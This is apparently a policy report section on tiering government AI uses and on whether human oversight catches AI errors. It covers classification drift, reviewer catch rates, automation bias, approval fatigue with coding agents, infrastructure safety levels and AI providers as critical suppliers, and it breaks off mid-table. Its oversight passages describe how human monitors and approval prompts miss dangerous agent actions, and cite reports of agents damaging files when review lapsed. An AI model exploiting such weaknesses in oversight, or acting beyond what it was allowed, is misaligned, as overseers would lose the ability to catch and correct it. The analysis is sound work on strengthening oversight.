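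### A drafting tool that drifts into deciding cases

A classification that is correct at first can also become wrong within months. Suppose a disability benefits office buys a general AI assistant in January to draft letters. A caseworker reads the file, decides the claim and asks the assistant to explain the decision in plain language. The office correctly records the assistant as a drafting tool.

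In February, a few caseworkers paste in long medical reports and ask for summaries. They still open the originals, so in the EU this could count as preparatory work.

In April the backlog grows, and a team leader shares a better prompt for having the assistant compare the evidence with each eligibility rule and list the rules the applicant meets. The EU exception no longer applies, because the assistant now answers legal questions about a particular person's claim. In June someone adds an instruction to suggest whether to grant or refuse the claim.

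In July the manager raises the target from 12 cases a day to 20, which cuts the time for each case from about 37 minutes to 22 in a working day of seven and a half hours. If a medical file takes half an hour to read, caseworkers no longer have time to read it, so they check the assistant's suggestion against a summary the assistant also wrote. On any sensible reading, the assistant's output is now a principal basis for the decision, although the software hasn't changed since January.

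In October, new staff learn to do the job only with the prompt. In December, an administrator fills in the annual return by copying the January description.

Reporting rules make it hard for outsiders to see how individual offices use a shared AI assistant. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, separately from individual uses. An assistant could therefore appear as one product for a whole department, with no entry for how the benefits office uses it. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Canada requires a new assessment after a significant modification, but a team leader who emails a prompt to staff may not consider that a modification.

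The Auditor General of Ontario found that the responsible ministry had set no roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking AI projects after they were endorsed. Ontario's approved chatbot accounted for only about 6% of staff use of generative AI websites between April and August 2025. The ministry could see which sites staff visited but did not monitor what they did there, so drift could begin in a tool that the office never bought. These findings show that a government can easily miss drift, but not how often chatbots end up deciding cases, which nobody seems to have measured.

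### Do different people choose the same tier?

The closest thing to a test of consistency is a very small study, *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), in which five AI ethics experts classified the same two systems under the EU Act. All five placed a tool that ranks job applicants in the high-risk class. They disagreed about the other system, which outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics. Three called it high-risk, one thought it was banned, and one couldn't tell.

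The researchers had picked the scan tool because its classification was open to dispute, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary cases. It suggests that agreement on an obvious case does not predict agreement on a hard one. They had also selected a system that scores people for welfare fraud, which is much closer to government work, but dropped it because journalists, not the provider, had written its documentation.

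Software can also put uses in the wrong tier. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier missed 12% of the high-risk scenarios. Its decision between the two lowest classes could depend on the choice of keywords.

There appears to be no comparable test of the US memorandum or the Canadian questionnaire, and no public audit that rescores Canada's completed assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists a guide meant to improve the "consistency and quality" of answers, so officials evidently saw room for improvement. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 published assessments in 2024, so outsiders have had little to check.

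Canada's newer AI register covers 409 systems, but Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that its entries obscure the human discretion and training involved in using the systems. An outsider would need those details to judge whether a tool merely assists an officer.

Officials can answer a questionnaire honestly and consistently and still arrive at a level that is too low if the questionnaire overlooks a harm. Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared the assessment of Canada's visa triage system with applicants' posts on Reddit, and concluded that the assessment did not adequately capture the effects of waiting and delay. However, Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants.

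### Correction or evasion?

Agencies can fairly respond to suspicion about relabelling by saying that reassessment should sometimes change a use's label. NASA first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then assessed them and found that they did not meet the criteria. The Department of Energy's relabelled uses included Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant that does not obviously belong in the higher tier unless someone uses it for something serious. The definition had also changed since 2024, so a use could properly leave the higher tier without any change in how people worked.

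This defence is convincing for Copilot but less so for some of the 32 downgrades that Brookings counted, such as machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices. A human agent may make every later decision, but the sorting affects which threats get attention first, much as a fraud flag affects which claimants are investigated.

Several agencies removed labels around the deadline. An agency trying to evade the rules would do so then, but a deadline also prompts careful officials to reread their lists, so the timing doesn't show which happened. The direction of the changes is only slightly more informative, because a narrower definition should produce more downgrades than upgrades even if agencies apply it honestly.

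Records of actual use would be much better evidence. They could show how often officers open the underlying file, how long they spend on a case and how often they depart from the AI's suggestion. An agency that had these figures before it changed the label, and published them with its reasons, would have a strong case that the change was a correction. Continuing to test and monitor the tool afterwards would strengthen that case, since an agency trying to avoid this work would have little reason to keep doing it.

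OMB could also give outside reviewers the records for the downgraded uses, mixed with some that kept the label, without revealing which were which. If the reviewers restored the label to most of the downgraded uses, that would suggest the agencies had judged them poorly, but proving a motive would require evidence such as internal emails.

For a check like this, regulators need a list of systems declared harmless. The EU will have one in its database, which will include systems that providers have declared not high-risk. The European Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register these systems, but legislators restored it during negotiations over the 2026 amendment, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026). The register will probably contain few entries until the delayed high-risk rules begin to apply. It will also omit the benefits office's drafting assistant, because the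 provider sold a general tool and the office never declared anything.

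## When does human oversight catch the errors of an AI system?

Putting an AI system in the correct tier does little good if the oversight that tier requires doesn't work. Reviewers can miss the AI's errors or overturn its correct decisions. How often they do either depends on their task, their caseload and what information they have besides the AI's output.

### Three modes of oversight

People can oversee an AI system by approving each decision, by monitoring it with the power to intervene, or by setting limits in advance. Under approval, the cyber agent that disconnects infected computers proposes each disconnection and waits for an analyst to agree. Under monitoring, it acts at once, and an analyst watching it can reconnect a computer or stop the agent. Under limits set in advance, officials decide which computers it may never disconnect and how many it may disconnect in an hour, and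 other software enforces those limits.

Kandikatla and Radeljić use the common terms "human in the loop" for active involvement in decisions and "human on the loop" for monitoring. They also use "human in command" for people keeping ultimate authority over the system. But their example of this is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions, which looks much like being in the loop. A rule should therefore describe what the person does instead of relying on these labels.

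Approval can stop harm before it happens, but every case takes some of the reviewer's attention. Monitoring takes less work, but it helps only if someone can notice the harm in time and undo or contain it. Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone being alert that day, but someone has to foresee the danger and maintain the limits. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox, which isolates the company's coding agent so that it can't damage anything outside, is safe, but users must configure it for each new capability.

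Users also switch from approval to monitoring on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An agency that requires staff to approve an agent's actions may therefore find that they monitor it instead.

### Five levels of machine autonomy

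Feng and colleagues define five levels of machine autonomy by the role left to the user.

| Level | Human role | What the agent does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Gives feedback and requests changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
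| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies missing information, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

A claims agent that grants benefits by itself but needs a signature for each refusal would be at level 4. At level 5, an official who noticed the agent misreading one kind of medical certificate could only let the agent continue or shut it down entirely. People who monitor a system often have more control than that, so many monitored systems fall between levels 4 and 5.

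The levels describe how developers designed the agent, but the person's behaviour can change how autonomous it is in practice. An approver who clicks "yes" every time turns a level 4 agent into something close to level 5. Feng and colleagues note that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something risky, it poses a similar risk to an agent that needs no approval.

Under one proposal, an independent body would test each AI agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it will operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed. The certificate would help an official confirm that a claims agent stops and asks a person before refusing someone, but it wouldn't show whether that person reads the file.

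*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) treats levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. It also treats an agent as high risk if the agent gets the worst score on any one of twelve dimensions, such as reversibility or the sensitivity of the data. This is sensible, because a tool with very little autonomy can still mislead someone who is making an irreversible decision.

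### When review adds errors

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a simple Bayesian model of what oversight is worth. The expected loss from a decision is

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm when the degree of automation is A, on a scale from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. Better models reduce P(F), while human oversight reduces P(H | F, A) by stopping failures before they take effect.

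Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that decides 1,000 applications a month. The system fails in 3% of them, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000 on average. If 85% of failures take effect, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch 85% of failures, only 15% take effect and the expected loss falls to $225,000. Srivastava and Sah chose these figures for illustration and have not tested their model on data.

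The example assumes very good reviewers. The model also counts only the harm from the system's failures, so it leaves out the harm done when a reviewer overturns a correct decision. In government, that could mean refusing a benefit to someone entitled to it.

Suppose an agency's AI makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30% of the wrong decisions, which corrects 600 and leaves 1,400. They also overturn 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, which creates 980 new errors. The agency ends up with 2,380 errors, 380 more than without review. The reviewers could still look careful, since they left 99% of the correct decisions unchanged.

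To break even, they would have to correct 980 of the 2,000 errors, a catch rate of 49%. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

c > w(1 − p) / p

where c is the catch rate, w is the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn, and p is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong.

Review that only slightly reduces errors may not be worth the money. At a catch rate of 60%, the agency would have 1,780 errors, 220 fewer than without review. If each review took ten minutes, avoiding one error would take about 76 hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error harms the person affected.

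The benefit of review also depends on how much harm each type of error does. Suppose reviewers check only refusals, and a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful grant. Correcting 600 refusals then outweighs 980 mistaken grants by about three to one, and the break-even catch rate drops to just under 10%.

Review is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. If the AI made 500 wrong decisions out of 100,000 instead of 2,000, reviewers who overturned 1% of its correct decisions would create 995 errors. Even if they also corrected all 500 of the AI's errors, they would do more harm than good unless those errors were worse than the ones they created.

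Reviewing fewer cases is often better. Suppose the agency can pick out 10,000 decisions that contain 1,200 of the 2,000 errors. The same reviewers would correct 360 errors and create 88, for a net gain of 272 with a tenth of the work. They could also spend much longer on each case. But the agency would need a good way to choose the cases, and nobody would check the decisions containing the other 800 errors.

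### How many errors people catch

No experiment gives a catch rate that applies to every government use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. Still, recent experiments suggest that a catch rate of 30% is not unusually pessimistic.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An agency therefore can't learn much from how confident its reviewers are.

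Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but feedback is easy enough to give that agencies should try it.

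Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a task where the checks had visibly failed, but only one of eleven when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that one visible failure won't keep a reviewer careful for long.

A much larger test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gave a worse result. In it, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which regularly asked for permission to run commands. At one point, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

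Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to worry than an engineer whose own files were at risk. But even if engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss most of them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

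Sending more cases to human reviewers can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. The busier reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious action, because approving has become a habit.

Human oversight also depends on what the reviewer sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Anthropic's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Some of those plans are probably rejected as a matter of taste, but plans are also much easier to judge than commands.

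A clearer display doesn't always make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but they were no more accurate.

### When people reject good advice

People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

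In the easier trials where the AI disagreed with them, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these trials. The public's confidence is hard to defend, since they got only 52% of the practice questions right, barely better than guessing. The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the experiment can't show this, and they were not officers making real decisions in a war.

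*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mistake by having 2,784 online workers check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. For cases like that, the 1% rate of wrongful overturning in the example above would be far too low.

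Some workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the others did, so they missed more errors but also overturned fewer correct answers. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect, though it was small and only the top tenth could win it.

Reviewers can also be bad at catching unfairness. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave AI advice to about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany making hiring or lending decisions. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. An AI designed to be fair reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). In this experiment, improving the tool did more for fairness than adding a person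 to check it.

Better AI may also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI becomes more accurate, so they can get worse results with a better algorithm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that similarly found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

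### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion lets people override an algorithm's good advice as well as its bad advice. The policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define it, and the explanations they recommend can make people trust wrong advice more.

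Green's second, more worrying argument is that when the public doubts a tool, the agency promises that a person will check its output. This makes the tool acceptable without making it more accurate, and lets the agency blame that person when the tool fails. In Green's example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the system and the chief himself had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

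Green concludes that if a tool is too unreliable to use without oversight, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the tool.

Human oversight may work better than it did in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Most of the nine used online workers with little stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. Seven studies used experts on realistic tasks, and of these, four found no evidence of automation bias and three found only weak evidence. This is limited reassurance, however, because the participants in the European hiring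 and lending experiment were professionals too.

Green himself notes that child welfare staff in one US county overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and that people can make better use of an algorithm if they reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

He also argues that overseers have an impossible job because they must check a system that predicts better than they do. This is convincing when both have the same information, but an overseer can sometimes find out more. For example, if a model flags a claim because five other claimants share the address, an official who phones and learns that the address is a homeless shelter can correct the model without being better at prediction.

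Fairness is another reason to keep a person involved. *Better together* includes accountability and empathy in fairness, and points out that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention. Someone facing the loss of a benefit may deserve to be heard by a person even if this doesn't reduce the number of errors. This is a good argument for a hearing, but it doesn't justify using a less accurate tool.

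Green's point about blame still holds, because even a very good reviewer can give an agency's leaders an excuse for buying a bad system. But he and his critics can agree that a reviewer should count as a safeguard only once the agency has shown that the review works.

### What a tier should require

A rule that requires only a named reviewer is easy to satisfy, and meeting it is almost no indication of how many errors that person will catch. A tier that relies on human review should also require that reviewers have enough time, information and authority, and that their results be measured.

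The agency should base caseloads on how long a proper review takes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so giving reviewers more time won't necessarily help them catch more defects. But a reviewer can't properly check a file in three minutes if it takes half an hour to review. The tier should also limit how many cases someone reviews in a row. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to judge it.

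Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the AI. They should have the original file and, where possible, a way to contact the person concerned. In at least some cases, they should also record their own view before they see the AI's. People did this in the aircraft experiment and seldom switched to a wrong answer. But they also stuck with their own wrong answers, so recording a view first helps only if the reviewers are good at the task.

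Reviewers need more than permission to disagree with the system. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that people will overturn fewer decisions if doing so takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature while accepting takes one click. This may be useful if they overturn too many correct decisions, but it's a bad way to catch errors. Asking for a short reason whether they accept or overturn would be more neutral. Reviewers should also be able to pause the whole system when they see the same error repeatedly.

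Finally, the agency should measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the real cases, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes. It must remove these errors before they affect anyone. Some should be hard to spot, since a test made up mostly of easy ones, such as mixed-up digits, would overstate the catch rate. The agency also needs to plant enough errors to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which is barely enough to show that they do better than the 49% in the example. To estimate how many correct decisions reviewers overturn, a second official should decide a sample of the overturned cases without knowing the earlier results.

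If the reviewers do worse than the tier requires, the agency should give them fewer cases or better information, reduce the system's autonomy, or stop using the system. Some systems act too fast for anyone to review each action, so their tier should require tests of the limits on what they can do and of how quickly staff can stop them. In 2012, faulty trading software at the US firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in the 45 minutes it took people to halt it.

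## What does the classification of critical infrastructure add?

The rules on civilian AI mostly concern decisions about individual people, such as refusing someone a benefit. Governments also have older schemes that rank systems by what would happen if they stopped working, leaked information or were broken into. These schemes hardly mention AI, but they cover outages and dependencies between services, which the AI rules address only lightly.

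### Rating a system by what its loss would do

US federal agencies have rated their computer systems since 2004 under FIPS 199, a standard from NIST, the US agency for technical standards. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), as the standard is titled, covers federal systems other than national security systems.

Officials rate a system separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system loses confidentiality if someone sees information without authorisation, integrity if someone changes or destroys information without authorisation, and availability if people can't use the system or access its information.

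The rating for each depends on how much harm the loss could do. It is low if the agency could still do its main work, but noticeably less well. It is moderate if the agency would do its work significantly less well, or if people could be significantly harmed but not killed or left with life-threatening injuries. It is high if the agency could no longer perform one of its main functions, or if someone could die.

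Most systems hold several types of information, so the system takes the highest rating of any type, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A companion standard then classes the whole system as high-impact if any of the three ratings is high, according to *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008). A "high-impact system" in this sense need not be high-impact AI, or contain any AI.

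Unlike Canada's points scheme, the highest-rating rule doesn't let mild answers dilute a severe one, but it can be wasteful. A control system with no secrets worth stealing may get expensive protection against spying because an outage would be dangerous.

### A benefits system and a grid controller

Officials don't have to rate everything from scratch, because Stine and colleagues give default ratings for many types of government information. The defaults are old but still in use. NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) lists them as a newly released dataset. GovRAMP, a US programme that checks cloud services for state and local governments, has a worksheet that fills them in automatically for the user to review. The US Department of Labor also refers states to FIPS 199 for assessing their unemployment insurance systems.

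Suppose one public body uses AI to decide unemployment claims and another uses it to control a regional electricity grid. Their ratings might look like this:

| System | Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Unemployment compensation (default) | Low | Low | Low |
| Benefits | Central records of entitlement (default) | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
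| Benefits | **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |
| Grid | Energy supply (default) | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Grid | Energy supply, adjusted for control of power distribution | Low | High | High |
| Grid | **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **High** |

The default ratings are only a starting point. The guide allows high ratings for integrity and availability where a system controls power distribution, since a failure could kill people. The grid's final confidentiality rating is higher than the rating for its energy data because disclosing details of the control system could do damage. NIST makes the same adjustment in its own example, a system that distributes power to a large military installation.

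The grid controller is therefore a high-impact system and the benefits system is not. This is reasonable if systems are ranked by how much a day's outage would harm the country. The defaults for unemployment compensation are harder to defend. According to the guide, altering this information or losing access to it would have "at most, a limited adverse effect" on individuals, but the effect would feel more than limited to someone with only a week's savings. The benefits system is rated moderate-impact only because it also holds central entitlement records.

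In the entry on those records, Stine and colleagues note that the more records an outage affects, the longer the delays are likely to be, and that delays can cause financial hardship. This approach accounts for that harm, which rules about individual rights can miss. An agency with careful human review and a good appeals process could still leave 50,000 people unpaid for a month after its software failed, and they would have no wrong decision to appeal.

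But FIPS 199 doesn't cover the harm that the AI rules are mainly about. Suppose the benefits model misreads the payslips of people who are paid weekly and refuses 4,000 valid claims. This wouldn't count as a failure under the standard, because nobody has leaked anything or changed a record without authorisation, and the system is running normally. NIST proposed in 2024 to update the guide to deal better with privacy, but this would not cover an authorised system that makes bad decisions.

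Focusing on scale can also hide serious harm to individuals. A tool that decides hardship payments for 300 people matters very little to national infrastructure, but a wrong refusal could cause any one of them to lose their home. An agency needs to assess the harm from an outage and the harm from a wrong decision separately, and a low rating for one shouldn't lower the other.

### Organisations and safety functions

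The EU's NIS2 directive, a cyber security law from 2022, classifies whole organisations. It lists eleven sectors of high criticality: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, managed IT services, public administration and space. It also lists seven less critical sectors, including food, chemicals and postal services.

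Large organisations in the eleven highly critical sectors are generally "essential entities". Medium-sized organisations in those sectors, and medium-sized or large ones in the other seven, are generally "important entities". Central government bodies are essential whatever their size. Both kinds of entity must manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers, and report serious incidents. Regulators can inspect an essential entity at any time, but they normally act against an important one only when they have evidence that it has broken the rules.

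Classifying whole entities, as the NIS2 directive does, is much easier than applying a test such as "principal basis", but it is coarse. A benefits ministry is an essential entity, so its payment system and its tool for tidying meeting notes fall into the same class. A European court's pretrial risk tool would fall into no class, because the directive does not count the judiciary as public administration. NIS2 also covers only technical cyber security, as the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) points out. The proposal would have governments match public-sector uses to assurance levels, which grade how well a service is protected from foreign control.

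Industrial engineers classify individual safety functions, such as opening a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a function that rarely has to act, the level limits how often it may fail when needed. At level 1, it may fail between one time in 10 and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so at level 4 it may fail between one time in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

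Engineers can work out the level from the hazard:

acceptable failure rate of the safety function = tolerable accidents per year / dangerous situations per year

If the pressure gets too high once every five years and the operator will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed (0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005), which requires level 3.

Human review looks weak by this measure. Programmers who checked an AI coding agent's work fixed 39% of its hidden defects, a failure rate of 61%, while safety integrity level 1 allows at most 10%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, just short of the 90% that level 1 requires. The comparison is rough, because a safety integrity level also requires evidence about how engineers designed and maintain the function, and neither test took place in a power plant. Still, a rule that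 relies on a person to stop a dangerous action should specify how often that person may fail, and the US, EU and Canadian rules on civilian AI don't.

It is also very hard to show that an AI model meets such a limit, because its errors depend on the situations it encounters. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* describes recent ISO work on a practical alternative, which is to surround AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI. A grid operator could let a model manage the load and rely on an ordinary protective relay to disconnect an overloaded line, whatever the model does.

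### AI inside infrastructure

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its oversight duties for such systems include, where appropriate, built-in limits that the systems cannot override, but the Act does not ban full automation in these areas.

Recital 55 of the Act defines "safety components" narrowly, as those that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components used only for cyber security. So a model that monitors for dangerous pressure is high-risk, but one that routes power might not be, because the grid can't run without it. The cyber agent that disconnects infected computers would also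 fall outside this entry, even if it could take a control room offline. The US list seems better here because it presumes high impact for safety-critical functions of infrastructure in general.

The Act also leaves open how much autonomy AI should have in each task. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* proposes four modes of oversight, and a single power grid could use all four. On an ordinary day, the AI balances the load within milliseconds without human involvement. It also plans maintenance while an operator watches and can take over. When a storm brings down power lines, the AI proposes an order for reconnecting districts, and the operator must approve each step. If the failure spreads across the country, senior officials decide what to protect first, and the AI works within the limits they set.

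This is more sensible than requiring the same level of approval for every action, since there is usually time to think before reconnecting a city but none while balancing the load. However, the proposal is untested, and switching between modes could go badly. Someone has to notice that a storm has become a national emergency. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* acknowledges that people misjudge more under stress, while AI struggles with events unlike its training data, so the handover may come when both are least reliable. The paper recommends exercises and simulations, which would at least give operators some practice.

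### Should an AI provider count as critical?

FIPS 199 requires that parts supporting the rest of a system, such as password files and network routing tables, get protection that matches the most sensitive information on that system. By the same reasoning, if one model serves both a grid controller and a tool for drafting letters, its provider needs to be reliable enough for the grid, but the letters don't need more human oversight just because they share the model.

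Financial regulators already oversee shared suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three EU financial supervisors used these registers to choose which suppliers to oversee. According to JD Supra's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*, they considered each supplier's importance to the whole financial system, its role in firms' critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it.

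The European Supervisory Authorities' first list of critical ICT third-party providers, from November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including cloud, data centre and network companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. The supervisors assess whether these companies manage their risks properly.

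In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party only if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), ministers must also consider the extent to which essential activities rely on the supplier's services, and the number and type of firms it serves. A designation usually takes about six months.

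Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle came under this regime in July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Designation is not an endorsement. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans (FCA, 2026, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*).

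Neither the British list nor the first EU list includes a company that mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, but British oversight covers only specific services, so it may not extend to those models.

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This shows that firms depend on outside AI for important work, but designation depends on how many of them use the same provider, which the 53% figure does not measure.

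The case for extending such a regime to government is that agencies can depend on the same supplier without knowing it. Suppose a tax office, a benefits office and an ambulance service each buy software from a different company, and all three companies rent the same model. Each agency thinks it has its own supplier, but a failure of that model could stop all three. A government would need a register of the model and cloud each deployment uses before it could sensibly designate any supplier as critical. EU supervisors had this kind of information from the banks.

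In October 2026 the British government proposed amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI developers as critical suppliers if, for example, an energy company used their models. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would get very broad powers to inspect companies and require tests, with little parliamentary scrutiny. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a milder account, in which the aim is to understand AI security incidents and the details will follow consultation with industry.

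Smith worries most that regulation will delay access to the best models, which British cyber defenders depend on. She cites research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Such delays are a real drawback, but the figures don't measure how much delay a duty to keep services running would add. An agency that runs a critical service might also prefer a model that arrives three months late to one that could become unavailable without notice.

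The objection is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Smith notes that their developers could also count as critical suppliers. But a developer can't switch off a copy that runs on a power company's own computers, so there is little reason to make the developer responsible for keeping that copy available. It is better to give that responsibility to whoever operates the copy. The developer may still need to report defects, since every copy shares them.

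In August 2026 British ministers sought the power to order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds and possibly in secret, to stop using a supplier's products (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Using this power against an AI provider could cause the kind of outage that designation is meant to prevent, unless the companies had a fallback ready.

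Designation also has little force against a provider's own government. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop AI systems among the gaps in British law. Filling these gaps would not have kept Anthropic's two most advanced models running for British users in June 2026, when the US government required licences for foreign access. A British regulator could have demanded earlier warning and a plan for moving to another system, but it couldn't have authorised Anthropic to break US law.

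## How can an AI provider fail a government?

A provider failure is any event on the supply side that stops, alters or compromises a system the government relies on. The provider need not be at fault, as when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026.

Six kinds of failure call for different preparations:

| Failure | What the agency loses | Likely warning | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
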